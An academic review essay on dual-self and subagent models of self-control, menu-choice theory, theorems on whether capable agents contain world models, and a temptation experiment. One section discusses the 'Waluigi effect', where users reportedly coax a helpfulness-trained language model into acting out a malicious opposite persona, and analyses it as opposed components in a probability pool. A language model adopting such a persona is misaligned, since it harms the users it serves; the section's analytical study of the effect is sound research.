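Embrey places the model among those in which the type of decision determines which self is in charge. The planner might decide how much of next month's pay goes into a locked account, while the doer decides what to do with the cash in her purse. This leaves out a common case, in which someone resists a temptation that is in front of her.

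In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), a patient long-run self can make the short-run self of the moment do something other than what it would most enjoy, but this restraint reduces the long-run self's utility. In an example with invented numbers, eating salad for lunch gives no pleasure now but 5 units of benefit later, while eating cake gives 2 units now and nothing later. The long-run self counts present and future together, so it values salad at 5 and cake at 2. The short-run self counts only the present, so it values salad at 0 and cake at 2. If restraint reduces utility by as much as the pleasure the short-run self gives up, salad leaves the long-run self with 5 − 2 = 3 and cake leaves it with 2, so the person eats salad.

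The model also accounts for experimental evidence that people find temptation harder to resist while doing a mental task. If the task doubles the loss from restraint, choosing salad gives her a net payoff of only 1, so she eats the cake.

In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) criticised the standard version of their own model. When the short-run self cares only about the current period, the model's predictions depend far too much on the exact timing of decisions. If a diner orders and eats at noon, cake tempts her. If the model adds a minute between ordering and eating, the short-run self who orders won't be the one who eats, so the cake no longer tempts her. The problem goes away if the short-run self also cares about the near future, but she is then less distinct from the long-run self, and the two are more like one impatient person.

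### The same behaviour from one agent

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe such a lunch without dividing the person at all. She chooses a menu in the morning and a dish from it at lunchtime, and her preferences do not change in between. Each dish has a considered value *u*, which ranks the dishes when she can commit herself in advance, and a temptation value *v*. A menu *A* is worth

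*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* each range over all the dishes on the menu. At lunchtime she eats the dish with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the difference between the *v* of the most tempting dish and the *v* of the dish she eats. Let salad have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and cake *u* = 2 and *v* = 2.

| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Worth of menu | What she eats |
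|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 | Salad |
| Cake only | 4 | 2 | 2 | Cake |
| Salad and cake | 5 | 2 | 3 | Salad |
| Salad and a more tempting cake (*v* = 4) | 6 | 4 | 2 | Cake |

When both dishes are available, the diner eats salad, but she values that menu 2 less than salad alone because resisting the cake is unpleasant. In the morning, she would give up something to keep the cake off the menu, even though she won't eat it. An ordinary utility maximiser, who can ignore any option she doesn't want, would never do this. If the cake's temptation value rises to 4, the diner gives in, and the menu is worth no more to her than cake alone.

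The formula is a rearrangement of the two-self calculation. The long-run self chose the dish with the highest value of *u*(*x*) minus the cost of restraint, and that cost was max *v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*). Subtracting one from the other gives

*u*(*x*) − [max *v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*)] = [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*).

The left side describes a long-run self that gives up utility to overrule a short-run self, and the right side describes one agent who loses utility by resisting temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that their formula fits a person's choices between menus exactly when those choices satisfy four axioms. Fudenberg and Levine accept that the basic version of their model is consistent with these axioms. Anyone whose behaviour fits that version therefore also fits the one-agent model, so we could not tell from any record of her menus and meals that she has two selves.

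An older approach, begun by the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, treats a person as a series of selves with different preferences, so that the morning self tries to outmanoeuvre the lunchtime self. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory has a limiting case in which resisting temptation is so hard that the person never does it, and this case predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's model. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) go further and claim that, in finite settings, a single consistent agent can reproduce everything the changing selves do and can also exercise self-control.

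The two descriptions have different implications for welfare. If the restaurant stops serving cake, Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is better off. Under Strotz's approach, this is not clearly an improvement, because the lunchtime self has lost something it wanted. This again raises Dai's question of whose preferences count, which the person's choices do not settle.

### What menus can reveal

Choices can still reveal other things about how a mind deals with temptation. Embrey favours models in which the deliberating self overrides the impulsive one only some of the time. Suppose a woman eats cake on two days out of three when it is available, without any struggle. If she knows this about herself, she values the menu with both dishes at ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 3. The menu is worth the same to the woman who always resists at a cost of 2. The two women therefore choose the same menu in the morning, but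 at lunchtime one always eats salad and the other usually eats cake. A study that recorded only the choice of menu, or only the meal, would miss part of the difference, which matters for the laboratory tests that later researchers ran.

Preferences between menus can also show whether a person faces more than one temptation. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's distinctive axiom, set betweenness, if a person likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, the combined menu must be no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. The axiom holds in their model because only the most tempting dish lowers a menu's value. The diner might also be offered crisps, which are as good for her as cake but tempt a separate craving for salt with a strength of 2. Salad with cake is worth 3, and so is salad with crisps. If she has to resist both cravings at once, the menu with all three dishes is worth 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, which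 violates set betweenness because it is less than the value of either smaller menu.

Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation could accumulate in this way, but rule this out to keep their theory close to the standard one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, question whether set betweenness is the right way to identify behaviour that temptation explains. A diner who broke the axiom this way would give us some reason to think she has two cravings, though she could still be one agent who has both.

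The cost of restraint may also rise faster than the temptation does. Suppose the cost equals the square of the pleasure she expects to give up. Salad is then worth 5 − 4 = 1 and cake is worth 2, so she orders cake. Now suppose she must order before a coin toss decides whether the kitchen serves her order or gives everyone the same soup. Her order matters only half the time, so ordering salad means giving up an expected 1 unit of pleasure, at a cost of 1. Salad contributes 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and cake contributes 1, so she orders salad. The independence axiom rules out this reversal, because the soup is the same whatever she orders and so should not affect her choice.

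In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine use rising costs of this kind to explain the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and this combination also violates independence. But rising costs do not require two selves either. In *Uphill Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2009) extended Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to include them, keeping set betweenness and giving up independence. Evidence of rising costs would count against the simplest one-agent and two-self models, but an amended version of each could accommodate it.

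### Enough rankings fit anything

We can say how many subagents are enough to fit any record of choices. Suppose each subagent is a ranking of the options, and the only rule is that one of the subagents decides each choice. A diner picks salad over cake, cake over soup, soup over salad, and salad when all three are available. No single ranking produces these choices, because the first three go in a circle, but two rankings can. One subagent ranks salad first, soup second and cake third, and it decides when she picks salad. The other ranks cake first, soup second and salad third, and it decides the rest.

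The same method can explain any pattern of choices among *n* options with *n* − 1 rankings. One option that the person does not pick when everything is available serves as the spare. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and the spare second. When she picks something other than the spare, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. When she picks the spare, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by a missing option makes the spare the best one available.

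With three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking can explain only 6 of them, but two rankings together can explain any of them. With ten options, there are 1,013 menus of two or more options, and nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices from them, even a random one. We therefore learn nothing about a person by fitting nine subagents to their choices from these menus.

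A model of this kind becomes testable if it has few subagents relative to the number of options. Two rankings of ten options, for example, still rule out almost every possible pattern of choices. A model also becomes testable if something other than the choice itself determines which subagent is in charge. If the salad ranking governs the diner in the morning and the cake ranking in the afternoon, she should pick salad over soup whenever she is offered both before noon. A fixed arbitration rule helps for the same reason. In the lunch model, the cost of restraint links what she eats to which menus she avoids, so a theory based on her meals can be tested against her choice of menus, and vice versa.

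### The inner rational agent

The planner and the long-run self can be read as the part of a person that knows what she really wants, with another part getting in its way. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes a similar idea in economics. Psychologists have found that people's choices vary with details that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Many economists treat such variation as error and try to work out what each person would choose without the error. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, with consistent preferences that nobody has explained.

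They argue the point with a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. Suppose an improved Joe had complete information and self-control, and unlimited attention and intelligence, but the same feelings. He would know exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts might not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no mistake in reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. The improved Joe could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but he might have to pick it arbitrarily, and we could not learn from it what the real Joe wants.

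Infante and colleagues question one possible defence, which identifies the rational agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2. They argue that reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and mostly assists it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself. They find models with a far-sighted and a short-sighted self reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit. They are more sceptical of Fudenberg and Levine's explanation for students' caution about laboratory gambles, which supposes that a typical student has deliberately limited her own access to cash.

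In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) searches for a mental process that could play the part of the rational agent. He considers people who choose today which snack they will receive next week. Hungry people choose unhealthy snacks more often, probably because hunger draws their attention to how filling a chocolate bar is. To correct for this, we would have to know how much attention each feature of a snack deserves. Giving every feature equal attention does not help, because someone still has to decide whether health and slimness count as one feature or two. Since attention explains both what a person chooses and what she wants when she chooses it, Sugden concludes that a further "true" preference explains nothing.

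The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the targets of this criticism, disputed it. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purified preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reached them. This defense does not have to assume a rational agent inside the person, but it does not determine Joe's purified preferences, because his attitudes could fit together in more than one way.

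The objection is weaker against Gul and Pesendorfer's model, because their *u* summarises the observable preferences of the diner when she can commit herself in the morning. It would apply if we called *u* her true preference, because morning is a context too, and she might choose a different menu if she skipped breakfast.

### Committees with vetoes

Joe's case suggests that a person's preferences may have gaps, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. The essay *Why Subagents?* represents such gaps with a committee whose members each have a veto, as with the eater who keeps whichever pizza topping she has. Give one member a utility of 1 for any pizza with pepperoni and 0 otherwise, and give the other a utility of 1 for any pizza with mushroom. The four possible pizzas then have these utilities for the two members:

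- plain cheese: 0 and 0
- pepperoni: 1 and 0
- mushroom: 0 and 1
- both toppings: 1 and 1

The committee will trade plain cheese for any other pizza, and either single topping for both. It won't swap one single topping for the other, because the swap always lowers one member's score by a point and that member vetoes it. *Why Subagents?* argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences are not circular. The number of members in the smallest such committee is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

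The essay also applies the idea to preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate states, and since she can't move directly from one to the other, she never has to rank them. Similarly, the traders in a financial market may make every profitable trade, but what the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders have become rich, so the market generally has no single utility function.

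The essay hypothesises from this that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee. The mathematics gives this little support. A committee can reproduce any preferences that do not go in a circle, so a good fit to such preferences is not evidence that the members exist. A committee with vetoes also explains inertia better than it explains akrasia. Vetoes would explain a failure to act, but a person who puts her phone in a drawer to finish a report and takes it out again ten minutes later has acted both times. One commenter suggested that people with a lot of akrasia are more like a tug-of-war between groups of subagents, which do not need to agree.

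Such a committee may also not last. Suppose each member now wants as many slices of its favourite topping as possible. On half of all days, the committee starts with one slice of pepperoni pizza and can exchange it for three slices of mushroom. On the other half, it starts with one slice of mushroom and can exchange it for three of pepperoni. One member vetoes the trade every day, so each gets an average of half a slice of its favourite a day. If they agreed in advance to accept every trade, each would average one and a half. Both would therefore agree, and the committee would then act like a single agent that wants as many slices as possible, whatever the topping.

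More generally, if the members maximise expected utility and can agree on lotteries, any agreement that they could not all improve on maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, which is a single utility function. *Why Subagents?* claims that its committees waste nothing, but it leaves out uncertainty, which lets the members gain from an agreement here.

The members have to agree to the contract before they know what kind of day it is, and keep to it afterwards. On a mushroom day, the pepperoni member would rather go back on the deal. A company can enforce such a contract, but it is less clear what would enforce one inside a person. The woman with the report might agree with herself to play games only in the evening, but the agreement does not hold at eleven in the morning. The argument therefore shows what a well-organised mind would become, but is of little use for understanding minds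 that cannot hold themselves to their agreements.

Missing a gain is also different from being open to exploitation. A trader might try to exploit someone with gaps in her preferences by offering her a mushroom pizza for her pepperoni pizza and free drink, then offering a pepperoni pizza without a drink for the mushroom one. If she accepts both trades because she has no preference either way, she ends up with her original pizza but no drink. She can protect herself by refusing to trade whenever she has no preference, as the committee does. She could also trade freely but refuse anything worse than something she has already given up, in which case she would accept the mushroom pizza and decline the second offer. That rule requires her to remember past options, but it prevents the exploitation while letting her keep the gaps in her preferences.

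### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, build uncertainty into the subagents themselves. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, which serves as both forecast and goal, since the subagent gives high probability to what it aims to bring about. To combine subagents, one raises each one's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales so that the totals add up to 1:

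*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … / *Z*,

where the weights β sum to 1 and *Z* does the rescaling. This is weighted logarithmic pooling.

Suppose two members with equal weight assign probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to three outcomes. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the square roots of their probabilities, which gives about (0.245, 0.3, 0.245), and rescales the result to (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). The most likely outcome is then the middle one, a compromise that was neither member's favourite. Averaging the probabilities would instead give (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), as if a coin toss decided which member acted. Under logarithmic pooling, a member can also veto an outcome by assigning it zero probability.

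Lee and colleagues chose this rule because of how neural networks work. A language model typically gives each possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding scores from several components is equivalent to pooling their probabilities logarithmically. Training also rewards the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word, so Lee and colleagues take log *P*ᵢ(*o*) as member *i*'s utility for outcome *o*.

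They can then check whether a member does better in the group than alone by comparing its expected utility under the pool with its expected utility under its own distribution. For the two members above, joining lowers each one's expected utility from about −0.90 to −1.33. Two members with distributions (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) have a pool of about (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), which raises each one's expected utility from about −0.36 to −0.32. These members share a favourite, and each gives almost no probability to the other's second choice, so pooling makes the favourite more likely.

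Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, two different members cannot both gain. The pooled probability always lies between theirs. If they favour different outcomes, both lose, and if they favour the same one, the more confident member loses. With three or more outcomes, groups of any size can all gain under logarithmic pooling, but averaging never lets everyone gain. Some members are so incompatible that no choice of weights benefits them all. A subagent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, as when a person benefits from joining a busy team but the part of her that wants sleep does not.

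These results depend on what counts as a gain. If a member's utility is log *P*ᵢ, the member is best off when its favourite outcome is certain. This utility is a reasonable reading of a network's training objective, but a person who usually drinks coffee and sometimes tea may not want coffee every day.

The framework has the same overfitting problem as the rankings. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents. A chooser who picks heads or tails with equal probability could be a single indifferent agent, a pool of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), or a pool of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Even if we specify some of the subagents in advance, we can always find others that make the pool produce the same distribution. Requiring every member to gain excludes some partitions, including any partition of this coin-flipper, since no member strictly gains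 by joining a pool with an even distribution. But the requirement does not identify one correct partition, because a small change in one member can cancel a small change in another.

### Opposed personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after a video-game character, the malicious counterpart of the heroic Luigi. Some users report that once developers have trained a language model to be helpful, it becomes easier to get the model to act out the opposite character. In the theory, Luigi is a benevolent component of the pool, and Waluigi is a component with opposing preferences.

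Suppose training raises Luigi's weight but must keep the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, a limit developers often set so that the model keeps its other abilities. If the limit is too tight to absorb Luigi's extra influence, something else in the pool has to offset it. Lee and colleagues conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise, and they calculate a minimum for the increase.

Their inequality supports a weaker conclusion, because other components that agree with Luigi could lose weight and offset Luigi's gain without Waluigi gaining any. They single out Waluigi in a special case where Waluigi is Luigi's only opponent and no other component loses weight. But the weights always sum to 1, so in that case Waluigi must lose whatever weight Luigi gains. Luigi's gain forces Waluigi to gain weight only if the components that lose weight are neutral towards Luigi or agree with Luigi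 too weakly for their loss to offset the gain.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, for small changes under the same limit, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing him reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This would matter to a developer who can change a model only slightly before it loses other abilities. But the developer would first have to find Waluigi in the network, and the theorem does not show how. Lee and colleagues say that their personas are names for directions in a probability model and need not match any circuit or character in a real network. Researchers would have to measure the internal activity of trained networks to find out whether they contain such opposed personas.

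## What theorems say about needing a world model

The economists' models divide a chooser by goal and assume she knows what her choices will lead to. Several theorems concern whether a capable agent has to know this. They are about the information an agent has, so they bear only indirectly on whether a mind needs a separate component to build and update a world model.

### The good regulator

Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem proves less than their paper's title claims, which is that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. By that claim, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees must be a model of the room. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that it shows,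 under several strong assumptions, only that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always does the same thing in the same situation. Conant and Ashby counted that policy as the model. But a policy of doing the same thing in every situation is also deterministic, and we can learn nothing about the environment from it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

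Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that uses a different idea of a model and applies to every good regulator. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, a doorstop has no changing inner states, but an observer can interpret it as permanently believing that the door is somewhere it will stay open. Interpreting a detective this way is more informative because her beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Because the theorem applies even to objects with no changing inner states, it cannot show that a mind needs a world model in the sense used here.

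### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result by requiring more of the agent. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees its current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal may also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

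For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80 per cent of the time, and δ is 0.25, the robot must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate, and this requirement is a regret bound. They assume nothing about how the agent learned or how it works inside.

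Let *p* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate *p̂* of each such probability, with

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Together, these estimates form a world model, since they can be used to predict the results of any series of actions. The bound tightens as the agent fails less or handles longer goals. For an outcome with even odds, a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. Raising δ to 0.9 widens that margin to 0.22, but increasing the depth to 1,001 then narrows it to 0.07. So even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information if it keeps a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

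The agent may still know little about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.01, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the bound allows an error of 0.015, so the agent could behave as if the outcome never happens.

### Reading a probability from choices

The proof works by giving a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a warehouse robot tries to grip a slippery box and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. We don't know this figure, and we can't look inside the robot, but we can give it goals and watch its first move. We offer it two ways to succeed:

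- turn left first, then try to grip the box ten times, with at most *k* successes
- turn right first, then try ten times, with more than *k* successes

The turn only signals which alternative the robot has chosen. After each attempt, the robot puts the box back if necessary and returns to try again. The best first move depends on which result is more likely.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
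|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

We start with a low *k* and raise it until the robot switches from right to left. A perfect robot switches at *k* = 7. The algorithm subtracts a half from this number and divides by the number of attempts, giving (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. More attempts would give a finer estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model.

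An imperfect robot may switch at slightly the wrong place. With a δ of 0.5, it can pick an alternative at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give estimates of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. It cannot switch at 5, because 0.15 is less than half of 0.85.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 200, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still recovered a fairly accurate model when the average failure rate was low. Greater depth hardly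 reduced the error for the least experienced agents, probably because they had learned the environment inaccurately and the algorithm recovered their mistakes.

But the agents in this experiment had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment tested whether the algorithm can recover that model from behaviour alone, not whether an agent built without a world model acquires one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

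Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that care only about the next step do not need this information. Suppose a robot's goal is to light a lamp on its next step, and it can press either of two buttons. It has to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. If the two are equally good, the robot can do no better than pressing the left one, whether each works one time in ten or nine times in ten. No procedure could recover even a rough probability from a policy for goals like this.

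The doer in Thaler and Shefrin's model, who cares only about enjoyment now, could similarly need only a ranking of actions. The planner, who wants £100 to last two weeks, has to compare whole sequences of events, and a ranking of single actions is generally not enough for that. If a mind contained a far-sighted part and a short-sighted part, they might need very different amounts of information about the world.

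### Randomised agents and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. In the earlier case of even odds, with a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the upper bound on the error rises from 0.075 to 0.12.

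For randomised agents, the proof also needs δ to be below ½. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between turning left and turning right, then carries out the plan perfectly, has a 50 per cent chance of success whatever *k* is, because the chances of the two results add up to 1. The best possible chance is at most 1, so the robot always achieves at least half of it. It therefore satisfies the regret bound with δ = ½ on these goals without any information about the box.

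In the extension to hidden states, the robot can achieve the goal even with no working sensors. It makes the right first turn and then moves at random, since it will eventually return to the box and try to grip it as often as necessary. It must know that gripping usually works, but it doesn't need to know where it is or whether it has succeeded. This works because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent whose observations never changed could be optimal without knowing any of the true probabilities. He also suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to act quickly.

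Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers tests based on what the agent observes. Different hidden worlds can then lead to the same behaviour on every test of limited depth, so good performance does not generally reveal the true probabilities. Good performance does require memory, because the agent must distinguish between two histories if they require clearly different predictions and the tests depend on the difference. For example, a robot that cannot see whether its gripper is wet has to remember whether it has just handled a wet box.

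Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be much simpler. We could offer a perfect robot a choice between gripping the box ten times in a row and failing some number of times in a row. It would prefer ten successes to three failures, since 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.028 and 0.3³ is 0.027. But it would prefer two failures, with a chance of 0.09, to ten successes. From those two choices alone, we could infer that the probability of a successful grip is between about 0.70 and 0.75.

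### Uneven competence

Real agents are better at some things than others, so it is unrealistic to assume a single failure rate for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that never randomises and decides only from its goal and the present state cannot keep δ below a fixed level at every depth. Small losses compound over long goals. An agent that does each sub-goal 99 per cent as well as possible has 61 per cent of the best success rate over 50 sub-goals, but less than 1 per cent over 500. For such an agent, the bound in Richens and colleagues' theorem is tightest at a depth of about 100, where it is 0.12 for an outcome with even odds, and it loosens as goals get longer.

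Lu and colleagues therefore look for guarantees about single transitions. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on whether gripping works, its choices must reflect an accurate probability that gripping works, even if it is badly wrong about other things. Their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so a tester must already know it to confirm that the agent does.

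Nayebi instead requires good performance on average, which is easier to satisfy. However, the bound on the average error then includes a term that depends on the average regret and does not shrink as goals get longer. This makes sense because an agent with good average performance could still be completely wrong about a few actions.

These results fit what we know of people better than the idea that they have a complete world model. Someone can predict her commute to the minute and have no idea how long a phone game takes. We can infer accurate information from her choices only where she is competent, so her general intelligence doesn't show that she has an accurate model of any particular thing.

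### Causes and changing environments

Richens and Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what influences what. An agent can know the transition probabilities without knowing all of these influences. Suppose a warning light and a buzzer always come on together. An agent that knows how its actions affect the pair can pursue any goal involving them without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone might disconnect one of them, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

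Nayebi shows that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities does not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. If a robot drops a box, knowing that another grip works 90 per cent of the time is not enough to determine whether that grip would have held this box.

### Information without a component

Richens and colleagues argue that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that a capable agent must have the information a world model contains. It does not rule out training an agent without giving it an explicit world model, because the agent could acquire that information as it learned its policy. They also think the result favours building agents with explicit world models, but the theorem does not compare agents built with and without them.

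The warehouse robot could work from a written list that gives a first move for each *k* from 0 to 10, which is right if *k* is 6 or less and left if it is 7 or more. The algorithm recovers 0.65 from this list, just as it would from a robot that calculates the odds, but neither 0.65 nor 0.7 appears on the list. Although the algorithm does the arithmetic, it starts without any information about the box, so the figure must come from the robot's choices. The list therefore contains the information, even though no part of it represents the probability.

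The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no real agent could store a list covering all of them. An agent that can handle unfamiliar goals would save a lot of space by storing the probability of a successful grip once and working out the rest. This is a good reason to expect many capable agents to have something like an internal model, but it is not part of the theorem. The proof needs only a small set of goals for each probability. With ten attempts per goal, a list of about 22,000 first moves would cover every combination of state, action and result in an environment with 20 states and five actions.

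Even an agent that stores the probabilities compactly may not keep them in a separate component, because the same units in a network could both store them and choose actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents its causal model internally. Nayebi comes closer to a division into parts, arguing that tasks which fall into separate blocks favour "informational modularity". But this depends on the structure of the tasks, and information can be separated without being stored in different places.

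The theorems also do not show that an agent consults its world model when it plans or acts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes one. A woman might always leave early for the bus out of habit, as though it were often late, yet tell anyone who asked that it was usually on time. Her policy reflects the delays, but the part of her that answers questions may have no access to that information. The theorems treat her as a single policy, so they cannot show whether Alexander's conscious and unconscious parts share a world model.

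A better test is to change one fact and see how much of the agent's behaviour changes with it. Suppose the robot gets a worse gripper that succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and it learns this by gripping a few boxes. If it consults a stored probability, it should switch from right to left at a *k* of 3 instead of 7 without any practice at these goals. If it uses a list, someone will have to correct the entries one by one. The 2025 theorem doesn't show which will happen, because it assumes that the probabilities never change, so it has little bearing on whether a mind needs a component that *updates* its world model. Researchers can investigate this more directly by probing trained networks for world models or comparing agents with and without a belief module.

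The recovered model also contains little information about the agent itself. It gives the probability of each result if the agent takes a given action, but not the probability that the agent will take it. The woman with the report could know exactly what would happen if she opened her game, yet be unable to predict that she will open it after lunch. The model includes some information about the agent's abilities, since a 70 per cent chance of gripping the box depends on the gripper as well as the box. But the robot could know that figure without knowing how much it depends on its own gripper.

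## Experiments on human choice and brain activity

### Paying to avoid a choice

An experiment has to record both the menu people prefer and what they then choose from it to distinguish a diner who always resists cake from one who sometimes gives in. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, recorded both for 120 people at New York University. Each participant wrote down a strange event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter looked at it in front of everyone and expressed surprise, to make them curious. Participants then spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments they had to type the last number they had seen, and each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the story during the task gave up the payment for one of the five answers.

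Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and freedom to decide during the task. They also said whether they would give up at most 50 cents, or spend at most ten extra minutes on the task, to get a menu they had ranked higher. Half the time, the computer gave a participant the freedom to decide regardless of her ranking. Otherwise, a higher ranking made a menu more likely but did not guarantee it. Toussaert could therefore observe people facing a temptation they had asked to avoid.

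Forty-three participants (36 per cent) ranked no access first, freedom second and guaranteed access last. Someone would rank the menus this way if she expected to resist the story but would rather not have to. If everyone had ranked the menus at random, about 8 per cent would have chosen this order. Twenty-five of the 43 were willing to pay to have no access instead of freedom. Only one of the 43 predicted that a person with the same ranking would read the story if given the chance. Twenty-seven of the 43 got the chance, and one read it, compared with 15 of the 60 other participants who were free to decide. Only three participants gave the ranking we would expect from someone who wants to avoid the story because she is sure she would give in.

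The offers made by the 43 fit a wish to avoid having to resist the story better than a fear of giving in, although the sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect of fear. On average they offered 14 cents to remove the choice, which was close to Toussaert's estimate of the money they risked losing by reading, so they might have been insuring themselves against a small risk of giving in. If so, those who were least sure of themselves should have offered the most, but people who thought they were very unlikely to read the story offered 15 cents on average, and the rest offered 13. Curiosity made more difference, since those interested in the story offered 20 cents and those who were not offered 7.

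The result counts against theories in which people restrict their options only because they expect to fail. It does not favour two selves over one agent who finds restraint hard, because the basic versions of Fudenberg and Levine's model and of Gul and Pesendorfer's predict the same choices. Toussaert puts the two models in the same class. Neither fits everyone in the experiment. Forty-one people ranked the freedom to choose above both other menus and eight ranked it below both, so at least 49 of the 120 violated set betweenness. The 41 may have been unsure what they would want later, and the eight may have expected to feel guilty if they chose to read. At least 30 people violated set betweenness if we go by what they would pay for instead of their initial rankings.

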